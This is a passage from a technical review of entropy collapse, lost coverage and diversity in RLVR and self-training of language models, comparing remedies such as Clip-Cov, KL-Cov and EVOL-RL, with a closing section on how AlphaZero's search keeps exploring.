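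Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when its entropy runs out. The fit alone can't establish this, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often follow a smooth curve whichever one causes the other. But low entropy could plausibly stall learning. If a model's eight answers are nearly identical, they usually all pass or all fail, which makes their advantages zero. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that, without entropy control, entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, so a nearly certain policy can hardly change.

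Jin and colleagues tested whether a model has to give up entropy to improve. They set a floor at the model's initial entropy and rewarded randomness whenever entropy dropped below it. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and ended higher than in the run without a floor.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0 percent on MATH500, another set of competition problems, compared with 77.2 percent for the best method tested. Cui and colleagues caution that other models and training data have produced different patterns, and they found no relation between accuracy and the level at which they held entropy. Their curve is best read as a description of what happens when nobody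 intervenes to control entropy.

### Remedies that act on tokens

The oldest remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. The coefficient is hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and with a plain bonus, entropy began to fluctuate wildly at the same point. Accuracy stopped improving in both runs. A modified bonus, AEnt, kept entropy stable and scored highest on five of six benchmarks.

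A plain entropy bonus rewards randomness at every token, including those where only one continuation is right. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* attributes most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to the minority of tokens with high entropy, and it favors raising the upper clipping threshold over adding a bonus.

That higher clip comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This cuts the minimum time for a token's probability to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 from about 22 batches to 16. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the change made entropy rise instead of collapse. The higher limit sets no target for entropy, so entropy can drift upward. Cui and colleagues found that it helped early on, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined. Their 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks improved from 45.8 to 47.2 percent, but its score on MATH-500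 dropped from 84.2 to 77.2.

Cui and colleagues' own remedies target the few tokens with very high covariance:

- *Clip-Cov* picks 0.02 percent of the tokens in a batch at random from those with a covariance between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update.
- *KL-Cov* takes the tokens with the highest covariance and penalises the model for changing their probabilities. The share was 0.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 percent for the larger one.

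KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did. It also raised average accuracy from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for the smaller model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for the larger. Clip-Cov scored slightly lower than KL-Cov on both. Other groups have seen smaller gains. Hao and colleagues, for example, measured 44.2 percent for GRPO, 45.7 for Clip-Cov and 44.4 for KL-Cov.

Clip-Cov can also fail outright. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a long run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly all of them failed. Most updates then had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens within the covariance band. Clip-Cov worked better for Verma (2026), who describes training a search agent on a small budget in *What Broke & Why*.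 Earlier versions had collapsed or exploded, and a higher clip wasn't enough, but Clip-Cov kept entropy within a usable range, though this is one practitioner's account of a few runs.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage to give uncertain tokens more weight. Hao and colleagues explain that high-entropy tokens undergo the largest changes in entropy, in either direction, so giving them more weight can speed up a decline that has already begun. They observed faster collapse than with plain GRPO, and Jin and colleagues found slightly lower final entropy.

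Reweighting methods scale each token's contribution to training according to its effect on entropy. Hao and colleagues' STEER estimates this effect and multiplies the token's contribution by a weight between 0.7 and 1, with the lowest weight for tokens that change entropy most. It reached 48.6 percent, compared with 44.2 for GRPO in the same comparison. Jin and colleagues use a simpler rule that lowers the weight of all tokens with positive advantages when entropy is below a target and raises it when entropy is above the target. Excluding tokens with positive advantages entirely raised entropy to 0.88 but reduced average accuracy to 42.7 percent, compared with 45.0 for GRPO.

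Raising the *sampling temperature* makes the model's choices more random when it generates training answers, without changing the objective. At temperature T, the probability of a token becomes proportional to p^(1/T). *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) restates a theorem from earlier work: with a basic policy-gradient method, temperatures above 1 increase entropy in relative terms and temperatures below 1 decrease it. The theorem doesn't guarantee better answers. If each token in a 500-token answer has a 0.001 chance of a fatal error at T = 1, 61 percent of answers contain no such error. At T = 1.5, the chance rises to about 0.01 per token, and fewer than 1 percent of answers are free of fatal errors. Real models can often correct an error, but the example shows why a temperature that helps when the model is choosing between strategies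 can ruin the routine steps between those choices.

Jin and colleagues tested most of these remedies with the same model and data. The first row of the table shows the base model, before reinforcement learning, and every row after the second uses four updates per batch. Accuracy is the average over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy, mathematics | pass@64, mathematics | pass@64, other tasks |
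|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Higher upper clip | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 50.7 |
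| Reweighting towards a target | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 50.0 |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 30 among the trained models, but their accuracy in mathematics differs by at most about two points. The method with the lowest entropy has the second-highest accuracy. Entropy seems to matter more for pass@64, where the two runs that ended with entropy below 0.02 have the lowest scores of the trained models. GRPO with a single update per batch still does as well on pass@64 as most of the special remedies.

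Small differences in this table mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to that benchmark and 0.7 to the five-benchmark average. Clip-Cov's 1.4-point lead over GRPO with one update equals solving about two more of these problems. Cui, Hao and Jin and their colleagues also each found their own method most accurate on average, which is another reason for caution.

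### Does training extend what a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning clearly makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but its effect on coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, is disputed. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025), which found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell steadily during training.

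Changes on a few difficult problems are enough to produce this pattern. If a model's success rate on a problem drops from 0.01 to 0.001, its pass@1 hardly changes, but its pass@256 drops from 0.92 to 0.23. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a small diagnostic study, found that the losses at large k were on problems that the base model rarely solves, which are also the problems where repeated attempts help most.

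Yue and colleagues tried two changes that might have preserved coverage. Increasing the group from 8 answers to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. Penalising the model for departing from a reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The second result is surprising, because one would expect a model that stays closer to its starting point to keep more of its coverage. Cui and colleagues found that such a penalty held entropy steady but reduced accuracy.

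*The Invisible Leash* (July 2025) gives a theoretical argument for this limit. RLVR can only reward answers that the model samples, so it redistributes probability within the base model's *support*, the set of answers to which the base model gives some probability. In contrast, *ProRL* (May 2025) reports experiments in which models trained for much longer solved problems that their base models could not solve.

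These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. The limit on training is whether a correct answer ever appears in a sample. If the success rate on a problem is 0.001, a group of eight samples contains a correct answer less than 1 percent of the time. Over 100 visits to the problem, the chance of at least one correct answer is 55 percent, so longer training can find solutions that shorter training misses. Training on other problems can also raise the success rate on this one, because the network uses the same weights for all of them.

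A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 0.001, this happens 77 percent of the time. A second set of 256 attempts from the same untrained model would then solve 23 percent of such problems, which could look like new ability. At large k, pass@k can also count correct guesses as solutions. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would also succeed at a rate of 0.001 and have a pass@256 of 0.23.

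Results at small k don't settle the question either. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions up to k = 16, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank as k grew. But the curves that Yue and colleagues describe can cross at values of k far above 16.

A model's pass@256 can fall even if it has learned to solve new problems, because it may also lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after every pass through the training data. A fair number became solvable, both among problems similar to the training data and on a separate benchmark. Over time, however, the model also became unable to solve more and more problems that it could solve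 before, which increasingly offset the gains.

The same study then restricted training to problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This suggests that much of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems the model already solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RLVR has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this obstacle.

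Coverage doesn't always fall. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, evaluated a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 checkpoints on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They conclude that training only made the model's existing abilities easier to reach. But higher coverage at large k would count against that conclusion by the test Yue and colleagues used. Bangera and Gupta also rely on probes, simple classifiers meant to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which worked about equally well at every checkpoint.

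*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), another study of models' internal activity, reaches a different conclusion. It identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as new behaviour. However, neither new internal features nor a constant ability to detect mistakes establishes whether a model can solve new problems.

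Jin and colleagues' results also vary by subject. Their models trained only on mathematics, where GRPO with four updates raised pass@64 from 68.4 to 71.3 percent. Pass@64 also rose on a coding benchmark, from 30.1 to 34.6. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it fell from 80.5 to 70.4, even though average accuracy rose from 22.7 to 29.8. The drop on IF-Eval explains why pass@64 on non-math tasks overall fell in every trained model.

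The strong claim that RLVR never extends what a model can solve looks doubtful, although the finite samples leave some room for it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that ordinary RLVR improves single-attempt success much more than coverage, and can make a model stop solving problems that the base model solves rarely. This evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized open models, so the findings are less certain for long training runs on much larger ones.

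### Telling sharpening from collapse

*Sharpening* means making existing correct answers more probable, and it becomes collapse when other correct strategies disappear. Token entropy can't distinguish the two. Suppose a policy solves a problem by either of two strategies, each with a probability of 0.30, and spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over 40 wrong answers. Training might change it in several ways:

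| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | All wrong answers | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3.70 bits |
| Sharpening | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 bit |
| Collapse with no errors left | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 bits |
| Collapse with all errors left | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 3.10 bits |

Sharpening reduces entropy by almost three-quarters without losing anything of value. In the last row, entropy hardly falls, even though the policy has lost an entire strategy and makes no fewer mistakes.

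Averaging entropy over tokens hides even more about how many methods a policy still uses. In the earlier example of a 40-token proposal, a policy that chose evenly among five methods averaged only 0.06 bits per token. Similarly, a model that solves mathematics problems can become certain about notation and routine algebra without losing any strategies.

Low entropy is still a useful warning sign. Jin and colleagues found that models with lower entropy gave less varied responses. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), a model that began reinforcement learning with higher entropy had lower pass@1 on geometry problems than two alternatives, but higher pass@k than both from k = 4. At k = 16 it led one by 2.0 points and the other by 5.2, and only the larger gap was statistically clear. The models were also trained on different data, so entropy may not be the cause.

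Pass@k is a more relevant measure, but it can also miss the loss of a strategy. In the example, either strategy solves the problem, so pass@k stays high after one of them disappears. It drops only on problems that require the missing strategy. Detecting the loss earlier requires sorting correct answers by strategy and comparing the proportions before and after training.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting how many problems the base model solves but the trained model does not. That count needs a control, because a model that solves a problem only occasionally will sometimes fail it by chance. To estimate how many losses occur without training, sample the base model twice and count the problems it solves in the first run but not the second. Only losses beyond that number are evidence of collapse.

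## Diversity loss in repeated self-training

Self-training usually works in longer rounds than RLVR, which updates the model after every batch of answers. In each round, the model answers every question in a training set many times, then learns to imitate the answers that pass a check. STaR applied this method to step-by-step reasoning in 2022, and ReST-EM applied it to mathematics and programming problems in 2023. Both are simple forms of expert iteration that use repeated sampling instead of tree search.

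Self-training leaves wrong answers out of the training data, whereas an online policy-gradient method such as GRPO lowers their probability. GRPO also discards each batch after a few updates, while a round of self-training produces a dataset. Before training on it, researchers can remove duplicates or add answers from earlier rounds, and they can use it to train the original base model instead of the latest one. These choices can affect how much variety survives.

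### Training on unfiltered outputs

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered outputs. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. Each generation loses some rare content or learns some wrong patterns, and if the next generation trains only on the previous one's outputs, nothing corrects the errors. Rare content disappears by drift even though no verifier selects against it.

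Keeping some of the original data makes these losses reversible. Suppose that 10 percent of each round's training text comes from the original collection and the model copies its training data faithfully. A phrase that has vanished from the model's output then returns in the next round at a tenth of its original frequency, and after ten rounds it is back to about 65 percent.

Spreading the data over several models can also slow the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model and divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text evenly among them. After training, each copy wrote continuations of passages from its share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, redistributed them as the next round's training data, and continued for ten rounds. They scored the models by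 perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen real text.

The best number of copies increased with the number of rounds. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, when training on all the data was an advantage. Over all ten rounds, four copies had the lowest average perplexity, and the best number kept rising in one experiment that was extended to 20 rounds. The group of 16 did badly at first because each copy had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved while the single model got worse. Replacing 10 percent of the generated text with original text in every round also helped, though less than increasing the number of copies.

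These experiments had no verifier, and perplexity measures how well a model fits Wikipedia, not how many different ideas it can produce. In the main experiment, the models generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which favours common text from the start. The results make it plausible that several research policies trained on different data would lose diversity more slowly than one, but they don't show how many policies to use.

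### Filtering with an answer key

Filtered self-training need not end in model collapse, because an answer key supplies information from outside the model in every round. Havrilla, Du and colleagues reported in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (March 2024) that variety increased at first. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. In each round, the model answered every question 96 times. They kept the correct answers, removed duplicates, added the answers from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the result.

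For models that had already learned from human-written solutions, accuracy and coverage on GSM8K improved together over two rounds:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | pass@96 before | pass@96 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41 | 48 | 72 | 80 |
| 13 billion parameters | 48 | 53 | 84 | 88 |

Part of the gain in pass@96 only reverses an earlier loss. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the human-written solutions for four passes before self-training began. After two passes, its pass@96 was still 76 percent. The average number of distinct correct solutions in 96 attempts at a training question fell from 3.7 after two passes to 2.9 after four. Training for too long on a fixed set of solutions can therefore make a model's solutions less diverse, even if people wrote the training set.

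Havrilla and colleagues measured variety both by counting answers with any difference in text and by comparing only the sequence of calculations. Both measures rose over the first two rounds. The variety of calculations then levelled off or dipped slightly, while the larger model's wording kept getting more varied until almost every answer was worded uniquely. Judged by wording alone, the larger model would have appeared to be exploring more and more.

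Removing duplicates probably contributed to the early rise. If a model writes one correct solution 60 times and another twice, training on all 62 answers preserves the 30-to-1 ratio. With duplicates removed, each solution appears once. But this removes only exact copies, so a popular method written in 60 slightly different ways still has 60 entries. That could explain why variety increased more in wording than in calculations.

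Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found a clearer decline in July 2024. They first fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the supplied training answers. In each later round, the latest model answered every question 50 times, and training continued from that model. They compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates the correct answers.
- Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes pairs of answers and makes the correct one more probable relative to the wrong one.
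- The third method alternates between the other two.

All three methods raised accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8 percent to 68.9 with fine-tuning, 71.0 with DPO and 72.8 with the alternating method, counting the best round of each. Improvement usually stopped after four or five rounds. Mistral's answers also became less varied in their word sequences, their meaning and the equations they used. Variety fell among correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the decline was not just a result of making fewer mistakes. Wu and colleagues call this combination of rising accuracy and falling variety *self-improvement reversal*.

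They also found that when a later model solved a problem at its first attempt and the initial model did not, the initial model could nearly always solve it within 64 attempts. This suggests that self-training mostly taught the model to pick answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, one of the four benchmarks, because its questions offer five choices and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one. It is stronger for mathematics and programming.

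Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on unfamiliar algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with fine-tuning and the alternating method but rose with DPO, so self-training didn't always hurt performance outside the training data. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three methods. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the wider gap alone doesn't establish this, because the relative gap can widen even when accuracy rises on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40 to 60 percent on the easiest level and from 10 to 12 percent on the hardest, the relative gap would widen from 75 to 80 percent.

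### When the filter makes mistakes

The best evidence about the cause of lost coverage comes from a December 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues. They had already found that pass@k fell at large k when models judged their own answers. They then repeated the training of Qwen-1.5-7B on GSM8K with two other verifiers. Pass@k did not decline over the rounds when the verifier was an answer key, but it declined as before when the verifier was the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B.

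Song and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong answers that pass the filter. An answer key removes all of them, but a fallible judge accepts some, and on certain questions the model then concentrates on a mistake. Their measurements suggest that many wrong answers passed when the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. It answered 53.2 percent of the test questions correctly, and filtering raised the share of correct answers by 4.1 points, so about 43 percent of the answers that passed were still wrong, averaged over questions.

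An invented example with two questions shows how such a judge can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. On question 1, the judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. On question 2, there is a tempting mistake, and the judge accepts 60 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. If the model imitates the accepted answers perfectly, the results are:

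| | Right answers, question 1 | Right answers, question 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Five rounds with the judge | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| One round with an answer key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Average accuracy improves because the gain on question 1 outweighs the loss on question 2. But the model could originally find the answer to question 2 in a few attempts, and after five rounds it often fails to find it in 16 attempts.

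The result with the answer key is compatible with the decline that Wu and colleagues measured, even though they also filtered with correct answers. Pass@k can stay high while a model loses correct methods, as long as one remains for each question. Errors in the filter explain why models lose correct answers. When the filter is accurate, drift can explain why variety still shrinks among correct answers, and so can any tendency of training to favour solutions that are already common.

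An accurate filter doesn't guarantee coverage either. RLVR can reduce coverage even with reliable checks, mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. GSM8K has fewer of these problems, so the experiment with the answer key may have been too easy to reveal this loss.

Filtering can be improved without an answer key. Song and colleagues asked models to check answers in several ways, such as choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" or giving a score out of ten with reasons. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, filtering with the first method raised the share of correct answers by 5.3 percentage points, and the second raised it by 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both checks raised it by 7.7. The test covered only one round of filtering, so it doesn't show whether stricter checks would preserve pass@k over many rounds.

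Self-checking barely helps on some tasks. When models filtered their own answers to trivia questions, accuracy improved by less than one point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Repeated training with such a filter would be close to training on unfiltered outputs.

### Selection by majority vote

TTRL rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, so its verifier depends entirely on the policy. Zhou and colleagues (first published September 2025) found an almost complete collapse when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, the model solved 10.0 percent of these problems in one attempt and 32.4 percent in 16. Afterwards, both figures were 16.7 percent. They can be equal only if the attempts at each problem all succeed or all fail, so the model had settled on the right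 answer to five problems and on wrong answers to the other 25.

Majority voting increased coverage for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger set of mathematics problems, raising its pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30.8 to 35.9 percent. But in most of the other comparisons, pass@16 fell below the base model's while pass@1 rose.

The researchers' remedy, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but gives more credit to unusual reasoning:

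1. An answer that agrees with the majority earns between 0.5 and 1, and one that disagrees earns between −1 and −0.5. An answer without a readable final number gets −1.
2. A separate model converts each answer's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two pieces of reasoning are.
3. The program computes novelty as 1 − (s + m)/2, where s is the answer's average similarity to others on the same side of the vote and m is its similarity to the closest answer on either side.
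4. The most novel answer on each side gets the top reward in its range, and the least novel gets the bottom one.

Because the reward ranges don't overlap, an answer that disagrees with the majority never gets a higher reward than one that agrees. Novelty only affects the relative rewards of answers within each group. EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit.

When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the 30 AIME problems and took the next year's test, the results were:

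| Training | pass@1, AIME 2025 | pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1 | 42.0 |

Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16. The component that mattered most depended on the training set. With 500 training problems, removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0 percent. With 30 training problems, removing the entropy bonus cut pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0 to 27.8 percent, while removing the novelty reward cut it to 37.4 percent.

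When the most common answer was wrong, EVOL-RL was also more likely to retain a correct answer that could overturn it. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of problems with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct answer in the minority. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45 to 38 percent under TTRL and rose from 45 to 56 percent under EVOL-RL. The set of problems with a wrong majority changes during training, so the two final figures may not cover the same problems.

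There is less evidence that EVOL-RL preserves a variety of solution methods. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions to the 30 AIME problems and judged whether they took different approaches. The share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11 percent in the base model to 22 percent after training, but there were only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

The same components for preserving variety also helped when the verifier was accurate. Adding them to GRPO with an answer key raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025.

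### Rise and collapse within a run

Performance can also collapse within a single training run. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (June 2026), Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive-programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. A program earned a reward only if it passed the tests. In one diagnostic run, pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The problems came from the same collection throughout, so the model wasn't forgetting an old task while learning a new one.

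Lin suggests that early updates strengthened useful behaviour, while later ones narrowed the policy around fragile patterns that had earned rewards. The drop in pass@1 is only indirect evidence about diversity, because a model that wrote a wide variety of broken programs would also score near zero. Performance can also fall for other reasons, as in the failed Clip-Cov run described earlier, where the immediate problem was that answers had become too long.

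The 200-step run used one random seed, but shorter runs followed a similar pattern. Lin chained ten training campaigns of 20 steps, each starting from the result of the last. With the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 at the end of the chain averaged 11.8 percent with REINFORCE and 20.7 percent with GRPO. More of the improvement carried over to the next campaign with GRPO, but with both methods pass@1 fell by about 17 points from its peak in a campaign to the end of that campaign.

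Stopping earlier helped REINFORCE. When each new campaign started from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and ran slightly longer than the previous one had taken to peak, the chain ended at 22.2 percent, averaged over three runs. The same rule with GRPO gave 17.0 percent, because one of its three runs collapsed in the last campaign. Penalties that kept the model close to its earlier state did not prevent collapse, but Havrilla and colleagues found such a penalty critical for keeping PPO, another policy-gradient method, from collapsing after more than a hundred updates. Whether such a penalty is enough seems to depend on the method and the task.

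Choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 can recover performance, but it doesn't preserve diversity. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, diversity was already falling while pass@1 was still rising.

### What decides whether a model narrows

Verifier quality is the best-supported cause, because Song and colleagues changed the verifier while keeping the model and task the same. Most of the evidence for the other conditions comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once.

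Variety rose at first for Havrilla and colleagues and fell for Wu and colleagues, perhaps partly because they started each round of training from different models. Havrilla and colleagues returned to the base model every time, while Wu and colleagues continued from the latest one. But Havrilla and colleagues also removed duplicates and kept correct answers from earlier rounds, so a method that the latest model had stopped using could remain in the training data. They describe the restart as crucial for performance but didn't isolate its effect on variety. A restart discards any damage to the model's weights, but the latest model still generates the new data, so variety can keep shrinking through the data.

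Drawing only a few samples per round tends to miss rare solutions. A correct solution with a probability of 0.01 has a 62 percent chance of appearing in 96 attempts, but only a 4 percent chance in four. Havrilla and colleagues also tried four attempts per question, which used far fewer samples overall and ended with accuracy only a few points lower. A small number of samples can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy while missing most of the rare solutions.

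Fresh data can restore what the model has lost only if it contains the missing material. New questions won't bring back a lost method if the model keeps answering them with its usual one, but human-written solutions or another model's answers might. In the mathematics and programming experiments above, the questions came from outside the model, so they couldn't become less varied as its answers did. When a model also writes its own practice problems, as in some forms of self-play, the problems can lose variety too. Its success rate could then keep rising only because it was generating more problems that it could already solve.

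## How AlphaZero keeps exploring

AlphaZero distils its searches into its policy for 700,000 training steps, which gives the range of moves it tries plenty of time to narrow. Silver and colleagues nevertheless found that during training it discovered and frequently played all twelve of the most common human openings in an online database. It also beat Stockfish from each of them. AlphaZero has several ways of making the search try moves that the network rates as unlikely, and later Go programs have improved on some of them.

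### How a search divides its visits

Each of the 800 simulations for a move starts at the current position, which programmers call the root. The search picks a move, then a reply, and continues through positions it has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network estimates the value of the new position, and the search adds this estimate to the running average of every move along the path. At each step, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

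Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, known as its prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number of those that continued with this move, and c is a constant. The rule is called PUCT, from "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

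The second part of the score is the exploration term. It shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly with the search as a whole, so it acts as a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. In the earlier example with four legal moves, suppose that the search has run 15 simulations and that c is 1:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
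| A | 0.70 | 12 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.08 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The next simulation goes to B. The final shares of visits are the network's training target.

If all moves look equally good, the search visits them roughly in proportion to their priors, because only then do their scores level out. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which describes the open-source Go program KataGo, notes this property and suggests that it helps the policy converge. Because of it, the search changes the policy only where it finds differences in value, and it has to visit a move to find one.

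### How a move can disappear

If visits were proportional to priors, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would receive 0.08 visits out of 800. In practice it usually gets none. Its share of the target is then zero, training lowers its prior further, and the next search is even less likely to try it.

A prior can fall this low quickly. Every visit to the highest-scoring move lowers its exploration term, so over a long search the scores approach a common level u. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the policy that would make them exactly equal. Setting every score to u and solving for the visits gives, for large N,

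share of visits for a ≈ (c / √N) × P(a) / (u − Q(a))

With c = 1 and N = 800, the first factor is about 0.035. If the best move already holds most of the probability, u is about 0.035 above that move's value. A move that looks 0.1 worse then keeps 0.035/0.135 of its prior, or about 26 percent. Four rounds of perfect imitation would reduce a prior of 0.02 to about 0.0001. On a scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.1 is five percentage points of winning chances, so a modest error by the network can push a good move's prior close to zero.

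*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) derives the same formula in a different way. It shows that the visit shares approximate the policy that maximises the average value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty becomes infinite if a move with a positive prior gets a probability of zero, so the exact solution gives every such move a positive probability. It also lets a neglected move recover at once. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 were worth 0.1 more than all the others, the formula would give it about 65 percent of the visits.

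The exact solution requires the value of every move, but a real search obtains a move's value only by visiting it. Grill and colleagues also add one imaginary visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero in their analysis. AlphaZero's training target doesn't include this visit, so a move's share can be zero. Grill and colleagues propose replacing the visit shares with the exact solution, which they argue is better when the search runs few simulations. However, their method still relies on value estimates from the search.

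### Noise at the root

AlphaZero's main remedy is to mix random noise into the priors at the root. Before the search begins, the prior of each legal move becomes

P(a) = (1 − ε) × p(a) + ε × d(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability and d(a) is the move's share of the noise. Silver and colleagues keep AlphaGo Zero's settings unless they state otherwise, and there ε was 0.25, so a quarter of the total probability is noise. Positions deeper in the tree use the network's probabilities unchanged. But every position that occurs in a game is the root of its own search, so each gets a new draw of noise.

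The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. A parameter α controls how even the shares are. When α is 1, all ways of dividing the total are equally likely. When α is much smaller, most shares are close to zero and a few are large. AlphaZero sets α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

In a chess position with 35 legal moves, the average share of the noise is 1/35, or about 0.029, but half of the shares are below about 0.007, and a given move gets 0.2 or more in about 1.7 percent of draws. The size of the share makes a large difference for a move with a network probability of 0.0001. The table below assumes that c is 1, that unvisited moves have a value of 0, and that the leading move's score stays at 0.15.

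| Noise | Prior used in the search | Exploration term after 800 simulations, if still unvisited | Simulations before the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 2.25 million |
| Average draw (0.029) | 0.007 | 0.20 | about 430 |
| Large draw (0.2) | 0.050 | 1.42 | 9 |

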